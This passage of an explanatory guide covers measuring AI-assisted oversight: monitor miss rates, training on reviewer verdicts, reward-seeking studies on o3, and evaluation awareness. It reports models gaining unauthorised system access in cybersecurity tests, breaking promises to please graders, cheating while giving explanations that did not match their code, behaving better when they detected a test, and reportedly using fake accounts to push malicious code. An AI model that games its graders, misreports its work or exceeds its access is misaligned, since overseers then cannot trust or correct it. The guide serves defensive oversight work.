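The team also has to compare the agent and reviewers working together with each working alone, because it can't tell from these measurements whether it needs both. Ideally, it would assign similar summaries to the three arrangements at random. Reviewers alone, reading 500 random summaries, would catch about 7 errors, compared with 84 if they read 500 that the agent had flagged. If the agent withheld all 500 flagged summaries without human review, it would stop 120 wrong ones, but it would also withhold 380 sound ones, while reviewers would wrongly reject only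 about 8. The agent alone would stop 36 more errors than the combination and withhold 372 more sound summaries. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, that would be better only if a wrong summary did more than about ten times as much harm as withholding a sound one.

This comparison can mislead if the people marking the results know which arrangement produced them. It can also favour an agent that makes the same mistakes as those people. UK AISI's research agenda calls for end-to-end trials that include human auditors, who may be unfamiliar with the code they are checking.

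### Testing the supervisory agent

The team can test the supervisory agent separately by running it on errors that people have already found. For example, AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using examples that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound.

A monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test cases. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when researchers prepared the test cases more carefully.

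An agent can also miss a problem because the relevant output never reaches it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident among them.

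Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that the search is reliable. A search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also alike because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find other kinds.

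The incident team should check that every summary reaches its agent. If 10% of summaries went out through a tool the agent doesn't cover, reviewers would catch about 76 errors a week instead of 84, but triage recall and the catch rate would still look unchanged on the summaries the agent saw.

### What happens when the overseen system learns from the verdicts

So far, the overseen system has made the same mix of errors every week. That mix will change if the team trains the system on reviewers' verdicts.

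1. Reviewers usually catch some kinds of error and usually miss others.
2. Training on their verdicts teaches the system to avoid what they reject.
3. The errors they catch become rarer. The errors they miss earn the same reward as correct work, so training does little to remove them.
4. The errors that remain are mostly those that get low risk scores or look right to a reviewer.
5. Triage recall and the catch rate both fall, even though neither the agent nor the reviewers have become any worse at spotting a given kind of error.

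Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. It doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone or even to know that reviewers exist.

The arrangement catches 75% of the 100 contradictions in the earlier table and 9% of the 100 omissions. As a simple illustration, suppose each round of training removes those same shares, and the agent and the reviewers continue to do as well on each kind as they did before.

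| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Omissions | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| All wrong summaries | 200 | 116 | 89 |
| Triage recall | 60% | 43% | 34% |
| Errors caught | 84 | 27 | 12 |
| Share of all errors caught | 42% | 23% | 14% |
| Share of the flagged 500 that are wrong | 24% | 10% | 6% |

Training has reduced the number of wrong summaries by 55%. But the number of corrections has fallen by 86%, so a team that counts corrections will overestimate the improvement. The risk scores are also out of date. About a quarter of summaries with a score of 0.24 used to be wrong, but after two rounds only about 6% are.

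The outcome is worse if the system replaces errors that reviewers catch with errors they miss. A summary that omits a confusing event may be more likely to pass than one that describes it wrongly. If half of the 75 contradictions removed in the first round became omissions, about 154 summaries would be wrong. Reviewers would catch 30 of them, down from 84, and miss about 123, up from 116.

The team would make the problem worse by treating every uncorrected summary as approved. It would then train the system on 116 wrong summaries as examples of good work, including 80 that nobody read. The team should leave unread summaries out of the training data. It should also avoid rewarding low risk scores directly, because the system could learn to produce whatever scores well, and a low score would then be poor evidence that a summary is sound.

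The verdicts from random audits should also stay out of training, so that the team has some measurements the system has not learned from. The team can use these to recalibrate the risk scores after each round. Reviewers may still miss the same omissions in the audits.

### Evidence that models learn to please their graders

The selection argument applies to any system that learns from flawed verdicts. More worryingly, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Its definition of a grader includes both the software that scores a model in training and the monitors that check a deployed system.

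Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to do good work and one that aims for approval behave identically whenever the grader is right. In the invented workload, they would differ only on the cases that the agent or the reviewers misjudge, and the team can't identify those cases.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

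They ran this test on two snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of reinforcement learning:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from either set of documents. The experiment therefore shows that the model became honest when it believed honesty would earn a reward, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. It doesn't show that a belief about the grader made an honest model dishonest.

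The pattern also appeared with trivial preferences, such as one style of code over another. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, that had been trained in how to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

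They cite two related studies from 2025. Schoen and others found that safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. MacDiarmid and others found that models trained to exploit faults in grading also behaved worse on unrelated prompts.

The o3 snapshots had received no safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave. The effect may not occur in all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or how its developers trained it.

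Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to study that difference. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

A persuasive explanation from an AI system can lead a reviewer to dismiss a valid flag. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an episode from November 2026 in which peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that give models a chance to cheat. Automatic graders flagged some of the runs. After skimming them, peralice thought the graders were faulty, because the model's explanations of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the explanations didn't match the code. An incident reviewer should likewise check a flagged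 summary against the logs, not against the overseen system's explanation of how it reached its conclusion.

### When models notice that they are being tested

Planted errors measure triage recall accurately only if the test resembles ordinary work. Suppose the supervisory agent recognises half of the planted summaries as tests and flags all of those, but flags the other half at its usual rate of 60%. Its measured triage recall will be 80%, although its recall on real errors is still 60%.

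The overseen system can distort a test too. The team might give it a confusing report to see whether it makes a mistake and whether anyone catches the mistake. If the system recognises the test and takes more care than usual, the team will underestimate its ordinary error rate. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that a model might also deliberately do badly on a safety test, or appear better behaved than it is.

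AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some weakened faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

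A model can consider this question and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't show how much the test results changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic. An AI judge with information about the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

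peralice measured the effect directly in one setting, by adding a line to the prompt which stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a single added line in a single task can't show how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere. But a team that tested only with the line would have thought that cheating was about a fifth as common as it was without it.

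It can be hard to tell a real improvement from the effect of a model detecting the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

The incident team can check its planted errors by mixing them with ordinary summaries and asking a separate model to pick them out. If the model does clearly better than chance, the planted errors are too easy to recognise and the team should rewrite them. If it doesn't, the supervisory agent may still notice something the other model missed, so the team should also compare the results with errors found in ordinary work.

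### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can also judge whether a company's checks would reveal a problem if there were one. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Part of its evidence came from monitoring its internal use of AI, where automated filters pass about 50 agent runs a week to researchers for manual review.

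METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

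Their doubt about detection matters because a clean result is informative only if monitoring would probably have detected a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, and monitoring finds nothing in 90% of cases where there is no problem. If it misses 60% of problems, a clean result lowers the chance of a problem only to about 7%. If it misses just 5%, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

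Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review.

### When to change thresholds, models or staffing

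An arrangement can go out of date even if nobody retrains the overseen system. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. A new database or log format could make the incident team's risk scores unreliable in the same way. The paper recommends writing down important assumptions, monitoring them and recording when they change. It also proposes using failures in real use to revise the requirements and tests as well as the software.

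For the incident team, this means tracing each missed error back to the step that failed. The definition of an error may not have covered it, the agent may never have received it or may have scored it too low, or a reviewer may have approved it. Several signs in the weekly figures are also reasons to change the arrangement.

| Sign | Likely reason | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Audits find more errors among unflagged summaries, but the flagged batch looks the same | A new kind of error gets low risk scores | Retrain or replace the scoring model, and audit more until it works |
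| Fewer flagged summaries are wrong, but audits find as many errors as before | The risk score no longer sorts well | Recalibrate it on audited cases, and pause training on reviewers' verdicts |
| Both the flagged batch and the audits contain fewer errors | The overseen system has probably improved | Raise the threshold for review, after checking with planted errors that reviewers are still alert |
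| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a session | Tiredness | Shorten sessions or add reviewers |
| Reviewers keep missing one kind of error, even when rested | They lack the expertise or the right evidence | Send those cases to a specialist or change the display |
| Reviewers catch planted errors far more often than real ones | The planted errors are too easy | Base new ones on errors that got through |
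| Engineers use summaries before reviewers reach them | The queue is too long | Raise the threshold or add reviewers |
| The agent does as well alone as with reviewers | People add little on these cases | Move reviewers to other work, but keep the audits |

Even without signs of a problem, the team should repeat the tests after major changes, such as a new version of the overseen system or the supervisory agent, a round of training on verdicts, or a new group of reviewers.

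Small changes in the figures may be due to chance. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors last month and 30 of 50 this month, they may be no worse at catching errors. A fall to 25 would be harder to explain by chance. Before seeing the results, the team should decide how large a fall will trigger a change, and it should set a lower threshold for errors that could do serious harm.
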